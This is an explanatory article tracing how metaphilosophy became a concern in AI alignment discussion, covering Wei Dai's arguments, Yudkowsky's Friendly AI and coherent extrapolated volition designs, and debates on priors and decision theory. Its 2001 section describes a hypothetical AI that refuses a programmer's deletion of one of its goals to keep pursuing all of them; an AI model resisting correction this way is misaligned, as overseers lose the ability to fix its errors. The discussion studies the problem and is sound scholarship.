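# How metaphilosophy became a concern in online discussion of AI alignment

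## What the concern claims

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that act as people intend. Most researchers in the field treat it as the technical problem of giving a machine the right aims and checking that it has them. Since about 2010 a much smaller group, above all the computer engineer Wei Dai, has argued that even a full solution to the technical problem could lead to a bad future. They reason that what people ask of powerful AI will depend on their answers to philosophical questions, and that neither people nor AI systems yet know how to answer those reliably. The missing knowledge is called metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, how it makes progress and how to tell a good philosophical argument from a bad one.

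Set out in steps, the concern is this:

1. A good long-term future requires right answers to some hard philosophical questions.
2. People answer such questions slowly and unreliably.
3. Powerful AI may force people to act on an answer, or may fix an answer for good, before anyone has found the right one.
4. So people must secure either the answers, or a sound method for finding them, in time.

Dai (2019) set out the case in a few paragraphs in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, along with five ways things might still go well. He thought it hard to follow any of them without something going wrong.

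The questions Dai has in mind include which beings matter morally, what makes a life go well and how much weight to give people who do not exist yet. Societies have long managed without settling any of these, mostly because their mistakes were local and reversible. A civilisation with very powerful AI would act on a far larger scale. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), posted the same day, Dai wrote that such a civilisation, if guided by wrong philosophical ideas, would probably cause "astronomical waste", the forums' term for losing most of the value the future could have held.

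In a comment on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, William_S asked Dai how right the answers have to be. He suggested that a pretty good future might need only modest philosophical progress, and that full solutions might matter only for the best possible one. Dai granted a significant chance of this, but he did not think anyone trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe should count on it. William_S was then willing to accept that philosophy deserves more effort because a great deal of value is at risk, but not that a decent future is out of reach without it. This is the more defensible reading of the opening step. The rest of the argument still works with this reading, though the loss becomes a risk rather than a certainty.

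Few people dispute that philosophy is slow. Dai's evidence is that humanity has worked on some philosophical problems for hundreds or thousands of years without final solutions, and that one person can spend a whole life on a problem and still have no right to be confident about it. He guessed that people would need at least another hundred years. Academic philosophers widely debate whether philosophy makes progress at all, according to *The unexamined philosophy is not worth doing* (Shan 2022), an introduction to a collection of papers on the subject.

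Most of the argument is about the step involving AI. "Force" and "fix" name two different dangers. An answer is forced once a society can copy a mind or settle another galaxy, because it then has to act on some view of whether doing so is good, even if it holds back. An answer becomes fixed when someone builds it into a system, or a set of institutions, that nobody can later change. The word "may" is there because neither danger is certain. A critic who thinks that AI could help people put the questions off disputes this step but can accept the two before it.

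### An example: simulated minds

Suppose engineers learn to scan a human brain, destroying it in the process, and run the result as a computer program. The program remembers the person's childhood, jokes the way she did and reports that it feels fine. A government tells its AI to offer the procedure to everyone who wants a longer life, to make the copies accurate and to keep them content. The AI does exactly that, without deceiving or pressuring anyone, and after fifty years almost the whole population has had the procedure. When asked, the copies say that life has never been better.

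If programs of this kind are conscious, this may be among the best things that ever happened. If they are not, the population has died out by consent, leaving only a very detailed recording. Asking the copies does not help, because an accurate copy gives the same answer either way. Some philosophers hold that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever it runs on, while others hold that consciousness depends on something about living brains that a program lacks. More data about how well the copies match the originals would not resolve this dispute.

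The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A health ministry asks its AI for the best plan against an epidemic, and the AI simulates ten thousand versions of the outbreak, each with ten million detailed people. The resulting plan is excellent, but if the simulated people were conscious, the AI has put a hundred billion lives through an epidemic to find it.

In both stories the AI carries out its instructions perfectly. A good assistant might have raised the question of consciousness before it began, but somebody would still have to answer it while people who could have had the procedure were dying. The officials could answer it themselves, using the slow and unreliable process that caused the worry, or they could let the AI answer, but then they would need some way to judge its reasoning. In the comments to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai wrote that from a selfish point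 of view he is a bit more scared of living on in a dystopia run by an AI that is "aligned in some narrow technical sense" than of everyone dying. He was less sure how the two compare from an impartial point of view.

### Two uses of the word "metaphilosophy"

Academic philosophers used the word "metaphilosophy" long before anyone applied it to AI. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Metaphilosophy*, the American philosopher Morris Lazerowitz claimed to have invented the English term in 1940, and he defined it as the investigation of the nature of philosophy. Its general questions are what philosophy is, what it is for and how one should do it. Narrower questions bear more directly on AI, such as what kind of knowledge philosophy can attain, what counts as evidence in it and what to make of philosophers' continuing disagreement. Cath, in another encyclopedia entry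 titled *Metaphilosophy*, cautions that it is not a clearly defined field in the way that epistemology, the theory of knowledge, is.

Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, objected to the word "metaphilosophy" because "meta" suggested to him a discipline that looks down on philosophy from above. He preferred "the philosophy of philosophy" for his 2007 book because, in a line that Shan quotes, the study of philosophical method "cannot and should not be philosophically neutral". Williamson (2025), in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, does use the word, defined as philosophical reflection on philosophy, but he still insists that such reflection is part of philosophy. He sees the theory of how we know things in philosophy as just the general theory of knowledge applied to one more subject.

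If Williamson is right, there is no neutral way to settle philosophical disputes, because any rule for telling good philosophical arguments from bad ones will itself rest on philosophical arguments that people will also dispute. Dai agrees on this point; he told one of his critics that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem.

On the forums the word has a narrower and more practical sense. Dai uses "solve metaphilosophy" to mean understanding philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning, and then programming that understanding into an AI. This is a demanding standard, because mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language so that a computer can check every line, and they can say what the check establishes. Someone who understood philosophy that well could build a machine that reasons soundly about consciousness or ethics. They could also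 tell whether the arguments of a machine built by someone else are good or merely persuasive. Checking matters as much as building, since a society that cannot check its AI's philosophy has to take it on trust.

Williamson's view of philosophy also gives a reason to doubt that AI needs any such theory. He regards philosophy as one science among others, no more different from physics or mathematics than they are from each other, and as the cumulative work of thousands of ordinary researchers. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), a forum post, argues that, on this view, if AI can automate the other sciences, it can automate philosophy too, since otherwise philosophy would be exceptional. The post concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right. Dai had written in 2023 that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works,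 and that it would be suspicious if the same AI methods happened to suit both. The first reply to the post argues that philosophy has nothing remotely like logic and set theory in mathematics or Solomonoff induction in science, though these are imperfect. Solomonoff induction is an idealised rule for predicting data that considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight.

The missing formalism is weaker support for the concern than it seems, because physics advanced for centuries without a formal theory of induction. Physicists had experiments, which exposed their errors whether or not they understood why the method worked. Another commenter on the same post saw this as the difference from philosophy, where it is easy to get stuck in a wrong answer because contradictions are harder to spot than in mathematics and observations seldom reveal mistakes. That seems a better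 reason for Dai's worry. An AI that learns from feedback needs some source of correct feedback, and in philosophy the main source is the judgement of people who disagree with one another.

Some readers doubt that there is a problem to solve. One commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences, and that people make things up from their habits and surroundings. Dai called this "definitely a possibility" and wished that more people would study it. If it is true, the argument's first step needs rewriting, because a good future could not depend on finding the right answers. There would only be answers that people would or would not stand by. The problem might still be urgent. A third participant pointed out that people would then have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing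 the work to something smarter than themselves, because even a very capable AI could not discover that decision for them.

### Four terms

An AI has *intent alignment* if it is trying to do what its user or overseer wants. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined the term this way on the podcast AXRP (2021). In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he had earlier asked for a word that would distinguish this problem from others, including "solving philosophy". An intent-aligned AI can therefore hold mistaken philosophical views, and so can the person it serves.

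*Corrigibility* is an AI's disposition to accept correction and help people stay in control of it. A corrigible AI lets its overseers retrain it or switch it off, and it tells them what they would want to know before they decide.

*Deferral* is the strategy of building AI first and then using it to help settle hard questions of value. *Is Metaethics Unnecessary Given Intent-Aligned AI?* (2023) gives the plainest version of the argument for it. Someone working on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true, could instead hand all that thinking to an aligned AI that is at least as good at the subject as they are.

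*Lock-in* is a decision about values or institutions that later generations cannot undo. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has discussed one way it could happen by accident. People might keep rejecting moral conclusions from AI that strike them as weird, and so "lock in something mediocre", in the words of the notes to an episode of Forethought's podcast.

Intent alignment and corrigibility would make deferral possible, and lock-in would end it. Someone who favours deferral can grant that philosophy is hard and slow and still see no need to do much of it now, provided that people with helpful AI would wait and would recognise a good answer from it. Dai doubts that they would do either. The Forethought notes also raise a version of the second doubt, which is that people might be unable to tell whether an AI was superhuman at philosophy, because it is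 hard to judge work beyond one's own level.

### The people and the forums

Outside this discussion, Dai is best known for his work on cryptography and digital currency. He guards his privacy, and *Could AI help solve philosophy* (2026), Forethought's interview with him on whether metaphilosophy has to come before trust in AI, uses an AI voice to read an edited transcript. Eliezer Yudkowsky did most to set the terms of the early debate. He introduced the name "Friendly AI" for AI built to have good aims, and in 2004 he proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Christiano became the main defender of deferral. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field, made a similar case against Dai in 2019. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is among those who came to the subject later.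 His essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* discusses a common sense in writing on alignment that the problem is partly philosophical, and perhaps especially ethical.

They wrote mostly for one another, at first on mailing lists and later on three connected websites. LessWrong is a public discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing on rationality. The AI Alignment Forum is its companion site for research posts, and the Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement concerned with doing the most good. Much of the reasoning is in the comments. Dai's 2019 post appeared on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and drew 31 comments, 22 of them written by Dai and Shah.

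## Friendly AI on the mailing lists, 2000 to 2008

The first discussions took place on mailing lists for people who expected technology to transform human life, perhaps within decades. By September 2000, members of one of these, the Extropians list, were debating "Friendly AI". That month, in a message titled *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Yudkowsky distinguished an AI's end goals, which he called supergoals, from the steps it takes to reach them. He thought the builders of a sufficiently intelligent AI could choose its end goals but not the steps. A mistake in the end goals would then affect everything the AI did.

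Such a mistake could also be hard to notice. In a passage that Dan Fabulich quoted in *Re: Frontiers of Friendly AI* (2000), Yudkowsky pointed out that the best move in chess is the same for a friendly AI as for a hostile one. An AI could become very good at chess, and at most other tasks, without learning anything more about friendliness.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), a near-book-length paper for the Singularity Institute, the small nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, described a "seed AI" that improves its own design. He thought the most likely outcome was that one such system would quickly surpass human ability and gain nearly absolute physical power, and he advised designers to plan for it to reach superintelligence in weeks or hours. Engineers usually find their errors by running a system and fixing what goes wrong, but Yudkowsky did not expect to have that chance. Nobody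 could count on being able to shut the AI down, so the first version could contain no unrecoverable errors. He also advised designers to assume that the programmers would "make fundamental philosophical errors". Moral philosophy became part of the engineering because a wrong view of what is good was now a bug that the AI might make permanent.

In a message that Ken Clements quoted in *Stablity of SIs* (2002), Dai wrote that superintelligences would plausibly settle quickly into long-term goals that never change. Human societies change because people die, try ideas that fail and learn surprising things about reality, and he presumed that superintelligences would not have these problems. If he was right, an AI that started with bad goals would keep them.

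### "Creating Friendly AI" (2001)

The simplest design is to give the AI a list of correct goals. Yudkowsky rejected it because an AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to protect them. Suppose it has three goals and a programmer wants to delete one. If the AI allows the change, it will later pursue only two of its present goals, and if it refuses, it will pursue all three. So it refuses, and the programmer cannot correct a moral mistake without overcoming the AI's resistance.

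He proposed treating the goals as hypotheses instead. The AI would treat "Friendliness" as the name of something outside itself, which its current description only approximates, and it would treat what the programmers say as evidence about that thing. In his worked example, the AI starts out 90% confident that some action is friendly. It expects a programmer to approve of the action 80% of the time if it really is friendly, and 1% of the time if it is not. Out of 100,000 imagined cases, 72,000 are friendly actions that win approval and 100 are unfriendly actions that win approval by mistake. When the programmer approves, the AI's confidence rises to 72,000 / 72,100, or 99.86%. If the programmer had called the action unfriendly, the AI would have become 99.9% sure that it was, despite its starting estimate.

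An AI built like this has a reason to seek correction. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has only an 81% chance of being Friendly. The AI can improve those odds by asking the programmers, so it would be foolish to prevent them from correcting it.

All of this depends on the AI's belief that the programmers are reliable, and it got that belief from the programmers. Yudkowsky thought this circularity was harmless as long as they were in fact reliable, but he saw that it limited how far the AI could trust them. An AI that read about human nature on the internet might decide there was a 0.2% chance that its makers were deluded about nearly everything. Nothing they said could then raise its confidence above 99.8%. Catching them in a deliberate lie would be much worse, because it would cast doubt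 on everything else they had taught the AI. He called an event of this kind a philosophical crisis.

To get through one, the AI would need to know why the programmers held their moral views. Yudkowsky called the causes of such views "shapers". In one of his examples, somebody proposes that the wishes of people whose surnames end in "p" should count half as much as everyone else's. Most listeners reject this at once because they expect any difference in how people are treated to rest on a relevant difference between them. An AI that had learned this expectation could reject the next arbitrary proposal without asking anyone, and could notice when a programmer made one. It would also regard its own design as people's imperfect attempt to carry out an intention, so it could repair a bad theory of ethics much as it would repair a typing error. In April 2001 Yudkowsky tentatively concluded that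 such an AI could handle any moral or philosophical problem that a human could.

This was already a plan for giving a machine philosophical competence, and it depended heavily on the builders' own philosophy. They had to start the AI off with a preference for altruism and a distrust of circular argument and rationalisation. They also had to be right that human moral views share enough common ground for "Friendliness" to refer to one thing. Yudkowsky expected selfish preferences to cancel out when added up across humanity, since each person's selfishness favours somebody different, while altruistic preferences would reinforce one another. That is a guess about psychology, and treating the resulting sum as the right standard also requires an ethical claim.

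Yudkowsky was least sure about where justification stops. If a conclusion can be no more valid than whatever produced it, as people tend to assume, then strictly speaking nothing is valid, because human purposes came from evolution, and evolution came from chemistry, which had no purposes. He proposed that the AI judge each of its principles using all the others, as human philosophers do, but admitted to being "still slightly shaky on this part". A set of principles can pass this test and still be wrong, and a second AI that began with different principles might pass it too.

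### "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004)

Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised the account of what the AI should aim at. In Yudkowsky's example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A does what he said without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, and proposed that an AI work out the volition of all humanity.

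The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, if they were more the people they wished they were, and if they had "grown up farther together". The third condition covers cases where someone's desires conflict. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who does not hate, the AI would leave the murder out of its prediction of what Fred would want. The last condition reflects the fact that people change their minds through contact with others, so the AI should not model each person thinking alone.

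For these wishes to cohere, many people's extrapolated volitions had to agree strongly, without much strong disagreement from the rest. Yudkowsky wanted to count the strength and consistency of preferences as well as the number of people who held them, so a firm, consistent preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. He also wanted it to be easier to stop something than to start it. If humanity's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but perhaps it should stop anyone from destroying the supply. Where the predictions were too uncertain or contradictory, the AI would leave the matter open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

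Within two days of writing these rules about agreement, Yudkowsky decided that most of them described a pleasant place to live and did not belong in the starting design, which he called the initial dynamic. The initial dynamic was meant to work out what humanity wanted and then write whatever should replace it, which need not be an AI. In June 2004 Yudkowsky told SL4, a mailing list he ran on superintelligence, that the collective volition would be the same function that made decisions about the AI's own code, rather than an outside standard for the AI to satisfy.

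The design leaves the philosophy to the machine because Yudkowsky did not trust anyone, including himself, to do it beforehand. By his own account, he had made a huge blunder about morality at sixteen that led him to think a powerful self-improving AI needed no moral design at all. He now thought that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three of them wrong. He also asked what advice one would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. One would want them to use a procedure that could correct errors they did not know they were making, rather than write their principles into the machine, and he thought he should follow the same advice. The strategy of specifying a process that will work out what an AI should aim at, instead of stating the aim, later became known as *indirect normativity*. Nick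 Tarleton (2010), in a restatement also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, likewise contrasted it with programming in any particular moral theory.

The builders still had to decide what counts as an improvement in someone's thinking. Samantha Atkins, a reader whose questions Yudkowsky answered in the essay, suggested that a few rare people might already have the vision everyone else would reach with enough wisdom. He replied that the AI could not start from "wiser", because that would require knowing whose idea of wisdom to use. It could start from "knew more" and "thought faster", and let the improved people define wisdom for the next round. But extra thinking time improves a person's views only if their way of thinking tends to correct its errors. Someone who reasons badly about ethics for fifty simulated years may only become more confident. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable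 starting points might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard, and did not mind as long as people ended up somewhere good to live.

Consciousness was a more concrete problem, because predicting what someone would think after fifty years may require a model so detailed that it is itself a person. Yudkowsky wanted to forbid such models, but he worried that the ban might distort or block the extrapolation, especially on the question of which simulations are sentient. The AI would need a working answer to that question before it could safely find out what humanity would answer. Yudkowsky left the problem open, writing "Ask me again about this problem in a year".

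The proposed final check also required philosophical judgment. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he was certain that something in even a very good future would horrify people today, as parts of modern life would have horrified most Americans in 1800. The judge would have to tell moral progress from moral disaster while shocked by both, and would need the same competence that the programmers had doubted in themselves.

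### Objections on SL4

On 3 May 2002 Dai started an SL4 thread called "supergoal stability", on whether an AI that rewrites itself would keep its end goals. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was among those who replied. Two months earlier, in *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) had posted a draft on Friendly AI for a book about his own system. In his reply to Dai, he compared the problem to forecasting the weather. He argued that intuition about complex systems is usually wrong, and that nobody would really study goal stability until they had an AI about as clever as a chimpanzee to experiment on.

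In *Re: supergoal stability*, Yudkowsky (2002) answered the same day that this was the wrong way to look at a Friendly AI. He said its builders would have failed if someone examined the finished system and saw only a complicated process drifting about instead of "a mind that understands philosophy". He thought building a Friendly AI was more like creating one's personal philosophy than like commanding a human or building a tool, but warned that the engineers could not rely on any comparison, because they had to build whatever made it apt. This describes the goal clearly enough but does not answer Goertzel, who had asked how anyone would know in advance that they had built such a mind. In another message that month, *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, Yudkowsky saw no great difficulty in keeping very abstract moral concepts stable, provided that the AI could tie them to concrete ones and kept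 getting feedback, even from a programmer pressing a yes/no button. The programmer's moral judgement would limit the quality of that feedback.

The 2004 proposal drew objections that were more political. Christian Rovner was troubled that 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and that the system could coerce individuals at all. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real possibility but refused to rule it out in the code, because a programmer who forbids all coercion has chosen libertarianism for everyone. He preferred to start with a collective decision because humanity could later vote to give each person control over their own affairs, while a system that began with individual control could never be changed collectively. This is a good reply, but it implies that no starting point is neutral.

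Philip Sutton asked what should happen if someone disagreed with the result. Yudkowsky said that nobody would be obliged to change their mind, and that the system would have no moral authority. He also guessed that the system would harm people by arguing with them or even showing its reasoning, because they ought to invent their own philosophies. This approach protects people's independence but leaves them no way to check the reasoning behind the rules they live under.

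Yudkowsky wanted little of this debate. He thought choosing a good aim was easier than building a self-modifying system that would keep any aim without wiping out humanity, and he compared arguing about the outcome to planning a victory party before the battle. He therefore announced that anyone on SL4 who wanted to argue about what kind of world the extrapolated volition would produce had to donate to the Singularity Institute, from $10 for 48 hours up to $1,000 for a pass lasting until the Singularity. People could still point out problems for free, but he promised to bill anyone who disguised speculation as a problem. The two seem hard to separate, since a prediction that the process would end badly is also an objection to the design.

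List members also kept arguing about simpler proposals. In *Re: Two draft papers*, posted in June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) defended his criticism of Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had suggested in 2001 that designers make recognizing human happiness the basic value of superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky usually warned that under such plans the AI would fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

### Copied observers and the everything-list

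Dai's other SL4 threads went well beyond the design of Friendly AI. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists "moral symmetry" (31 December 2002), "'friendly' humans?" (31 December 2003), "uncertainty in mathematics" (August 2005), "answers I'd like from an SI" (November 2007) and "Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers" (September 2008). "Moral symmetry" is also Yudkowsky's name for the expectation behind the surname example. Several of these subjects go back to questions about probability he had been asking elsewhere since 1997.

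In September of that year he posted a "copying related probability question" to the Extropians list, and in January 1998 he announced his own list, the everything-list, for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. Copying people makes some probabilities hard to assign. Suppose you fall asleep knowing that a machine will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, you wake up as usual. If it lands tails, the machine makes 999 copies of you, and a thousand people wake up with your memories. When you wake, how likely is it that the coin landed tails? One answer is a half, because the coin was fair. Another is 1,000/1,001, because nearly all the people who could be having your experience are in the tails case. Both sides can agree on every physical fact, so no experiment will settle the question.

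Dai tried several approaches. His post of 21 January 1999 seems to contain the first version of a theory later called UDASSA, which gives more weight to possible observers that a shorter computer program can pick out. On 14 June 2002 he argued against the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all observers. That August he proposed "a framework for multiverse decision theory". In September 2007 he posted arguments against the approach he had helped to start.

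The puzzles matter for Yudkowsky's designs because both designs relied on Bayesian probability for what moral rules could not do. The 2001 AI reached its 99.86% by counting imagined cases, and in 2004 he hoped to define humanity's volition so precisely that "simple Bayesian intelligence" could estimate it. But software is easy to copy, and people disagree about what to count once there are copies. An AI might therefore need to answer that philosophical question correctly before it could weigh the evidence on any other.

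In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai recalled these years as a series of steps, each prompted by a question about the one before, and gave approximate ages. At 15 he was interested in the philosophy of science, and at 20 he thought that Bayesian probability, combined with the universal prior (the starting weights that Solomonoff induction gives to hypotheses), looked like an elegant solution to it. Then he ran into puzzles about copying and forgetting. At 25 he turned to decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, partly to find out where probability comes from and partly because getting decision theory right might be important for AI. At about 35 he asked where decision theory comes from, and decided that it seems to come "from philosophers trying to do philosophy". He estimated that each step had left behind 90 to 99% of the people who had come with him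 that far.

The dates of the posts suggest a less orderly path. Dai was already writing about "probability and decision theory" in March 1998, and he was still working on copied observers in 2007. None of his mailing-list thread titles cont
 the word "metaphilosophy". He first used a form of it in a title in July 2010, after he had moved to LessWrong.

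## From decision theory to "Metaphilosophical Mysteries", 2009 to 2013

Dai came to metaphilosophy by finding problems with a theory of ideal reasoning that many people on LessWrong took for granted. The theory has three parts. The first, *expected-utility maximisation*, is a rule for choosing what to do. For each action, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, then take the action with the highest total. Someone who cares only about money should pay $2 for a 30% chance of $10, because the chance is worth $3. The second, *Bayesian updating*, is a rule for changing your mind. You give each hypothesis a starting probability, called a prior. When you get new evidence, you multiply each prior by how probable that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

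The *universal prior* supplies the starting probabilities. Each hypothesis is a computer program that prints a stream of data, and a program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of seeing some string of data is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with that string. As data comes in, you drop the programs whose output doesn't match it.

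The preference for short programs makes learning possible. If you gave every string of a million bits the same probability, you would still think a zero as likely as a one after seeing nothing but ones. Under the universal prior, the very short program that prints ones forever would soon have most of the weight.

By 2010 Dai thought that Bayesian updating and the universal prior were both probably wrong or incomplete.

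### A box that no program can match

His doubts about the prior went back to a story he had posted to the everything-list. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagined aliens offering to sell people black boxes that solve the halting problem, which is to work out whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. The aliens' box answers one question an hour, and nobody may open it. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong, so many people get ready to buy. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses the universal prior, and it announces that such a box has zero probability of existing and that the sample must have been lucky.

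Suppose a person starts by giving the aliens' claim one chance in a billion, and the only other explanation they consider is luck. A box that guesses gets each yes-or-no question right half the time, so every correct answer doubles the odds in favour of the claim. After 24 hours the odds are still about 60 to 1 against it. After 48 hours they are about 280,000 to 1 in favour. The AI starts by giving the claim a probability of zero, because no program describes a universe that contains the box, so no number of correct answers can raise it.

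Hal Finney, another member of the list, asked how well anyone could test such a box. Dai suggested choosing a random solution first and then building a hard problem around it.

Dai pointed out that any prior expanded to include more powerful machines would have the same problem, because it would give zero probability to machines more powerful still. He had also tried weighting things by the length of their shortest description in set theory, a language in which mathematicians can state almost everything they study. This allowed for the aliens' box but ruled out a device that could decide the truth of every statement in set theory. From the story, Goertzel drew the more modest conclusion that this particular formal theory of learning was flawed and a different one might still work.

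In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) gave a reason to doubt that a better prior would help. For any prior that someone can write down, and any tiny probability that has a short name, one can describe an object as "the first to which the prior gives a probability smaller than that". This description is short, so a prior that favours objects with short descriptions should have given the object a higher probability.

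Yudkowsky replied in the same thread that the universal prior is meant to predict the universe as well as any computable method can, and does not need to assume that the universe is computable. If a computer could carry out a person's reasoning, including reasoning about uncomputable things, then some program among the prior's hypotheses already reasons that way.

To derive the guarantee, suppose a rival predictor has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in the mixture. The mixture then gives any data at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability the rival gives it. If you score both by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the mixture can never fall more than 100 bits behind, however much data they predict. A 100-bit lead is what the rival would gain by correctly calling 100 coin tosses that the mixture could only guess.

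This exposes a mistake in the story of the box. For any finite list of answers, there is a program that prints it, so an AI with the universal prior would not have to attribute the box's record to luck. It would learn to expect correct answers just as people do. The argument continued in the comments on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (Dai 2010), where a reader called cousin_it first defended the zero-probability objection and then, after thinking about Yudkowsky's reply for two days, apologised for having been wrong. Another commenter pointed out that some computable devices would pass every test that anyone in this universe has the resources to run. One example is a box that recognises exactly those programs that can be proved to halt in a proof shorter than some unimaginably large length. A person who decides that the aliens have sold them a true halting oracle has therefore gone beyond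 the evidence. The AI cannot entertain that belief, but it is hard to see how this would make its predictions worse.

Dai conceded that a computable person could not beat the universal prior at prediction, so he looked for a case in which using the prior would lead to worse decisions. His best example uses the busy beaver numbers. The nth one is roughly the length of the longest string of ones that any program of size n can print before it stops, and they grow faster than any sequence a program can calculate. In Dai's game, a machine shows one symbol per round, producing runs of ones whose lengths are busy beaver numbers, with a single zero after each run. A bet on zero pays 1 if a zero appears, while a bet on one always pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

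Someone who knows the rule cannot calculate when the next zero will come, but they can prove it is so far off that they will earn more by always betting on one. An agent using the universal prior overestimates the chance of a zero in rounds that are easy to describe, such as twice the last busy beaver number. It bets on zero in those rounds and gives up the sure payment infinitely often, so its losses have no limit.

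A critic objected that the person in the game has been told the rule, and that someone who is quick to see busy beaver numbers in a long run of ones will do worse when the ones have another cause. Dai answered that the usual guarantee is supposed to hold even against rivals with inside knowledge. In 2010 Yudkowsky conceded that someone who reasons with symbols might make better decisions in an uncomputable world, though not better predictions of what they would observe.

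His reply therefore holds up as a claim about prediction, but it doesn't settle whether a reasoner should be judged by its predictions, its decisions or its beliefs about what exists. The participants switched between all three standards and could not use Bayes' rule or the universal prior to determine which was right. They had to argue about it, which a machine that only applied those two rules could not have done.

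### When updating loses money

A thought experiment called *counterfactual mugging* illustrates Dai's complaint about Bayesian updating. Someone who predicts people's behaviour perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, they ask you for $100. If it lands heads, they give you $10,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid after tails. The question is whether you should pay once you know the coin has landed tails.

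An agent that updates on the coin toss now gives heads a probability of zero, so it sees paying as a pure loss and refuses. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, while refusing was worth nothing. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai introduced what became *updateless decision theory* in August 2009. An agent that follows this theory pays, because it sticks to the policy that looked best before it saw any evidence. That November, Dai discussed a paper by Paolo Ghirardato that gave the exact conditions under which an agent's choices amount to expected-utility maximisation with Bayesian updating. He pointed out that counterfactual mugging violates one of them.

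One commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* disagreed, arguing that Bayesian updating is always right and that the only question is how to approximate it. Another remarked that anyone can invent a situation whose rules reward people for not updating. The example is indeed odd, but an AI that others can copy or simulate might meet such situations quite often.

### The post of July 2010

Dai had seen people find faults in rules that were supposed to describe perfect reasoning. On 27 July 2010, he asked on LessWrong what ability had let them do this, and whether an AI would have it too.

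Dai opens the post by saying that, to create Friendly AI, people seem to need to solve either metaphilosophy or most of the outstanding problems in philosophy, and that they have only decades to do it. He was not optimistic about either, but he thought metaphilosophy looked slightly easier, or at least that people had put less work into it.

Dai then argued that human philosophy is surprisingly effective. People started with no concept of probability, studied gambles and expected value, then worked out subjective probability, Bayesian updating and the universal prior, and recently began to see what was wrong with the last two. This is surprising because evolution cannot plan ahead, and it is hard to see how this kind of thinking would have helped foragers or early farmers. The ability also doesn't seem to come automatically with intelligence. A machine that maximised expected utility using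 the universal prior could be extremely capable, but Dai thought it would never realise that its prior was wrong.

He offered three possible explanations:

1. Almost all possible minds can do philosophy, and the utility maximiser is a strange exception.
2. Evolution produced the ability as a side effect of selecting for something else.
3. The ability is rare, and humans have it by luck.

Dai did not know how to tell which was right, but the answer matters a great deal to anyone building an AI. If the first is true, a capable AI will probably learn to do philosophy without special help. If the third is true, the builders will have to put the ability in, and they do not know what it is. The implications of the second are less clear, because they depend on what the "something else" was and whether AI training also selects for it.

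Dai also asked in the post why objective truth seems much harder to find in ethics than in decision theory. If the universal prior is wrong, it seems to be wrong for everyone, and a mind that cannot see this is defective. In ethics, he wrote, it is hard to do better than Yudkowsky's view, which identifies morality with a "huge blob of computation" particular to human minds. The difference is puzzling because both subjects are about what one ought to do, and a utility maximiser would be equally unmoved by an argument in either.

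### What the commenters made of it

By February 2018 the post had 255 comments. SilasBarta made the bluntest complaint, asking what Dai meant by "philosophy", why a highly intelligent mind should need to do it, and what would count as a metaphilosophical insight. Another critic thought "philosophy" changed its meaning halfway through the post. Dai had used the history of probability, which most people would call mathematics, to show that philosophy works, but his example of a hard philosophical subject was ethics.

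Dai replied that someone has to do philosophy before the mathematics can start, because problems do not come stated as equations and somebody must decide which concepts to use. When a reader suggested that metaphilosophy would need a lot of neuroscience and psychology, he pointed out that people might have thought the same about decision theory before John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out expected utility. Both replies are reasonable, but neither defines philosophy, and Dai did not give an account of what it is until 2019. He admitted that he put little effort into winning readers over. He said this was because he mainly wanted answers to questions that confused him, but added that he might be rationalising and just be too lazy to write well.

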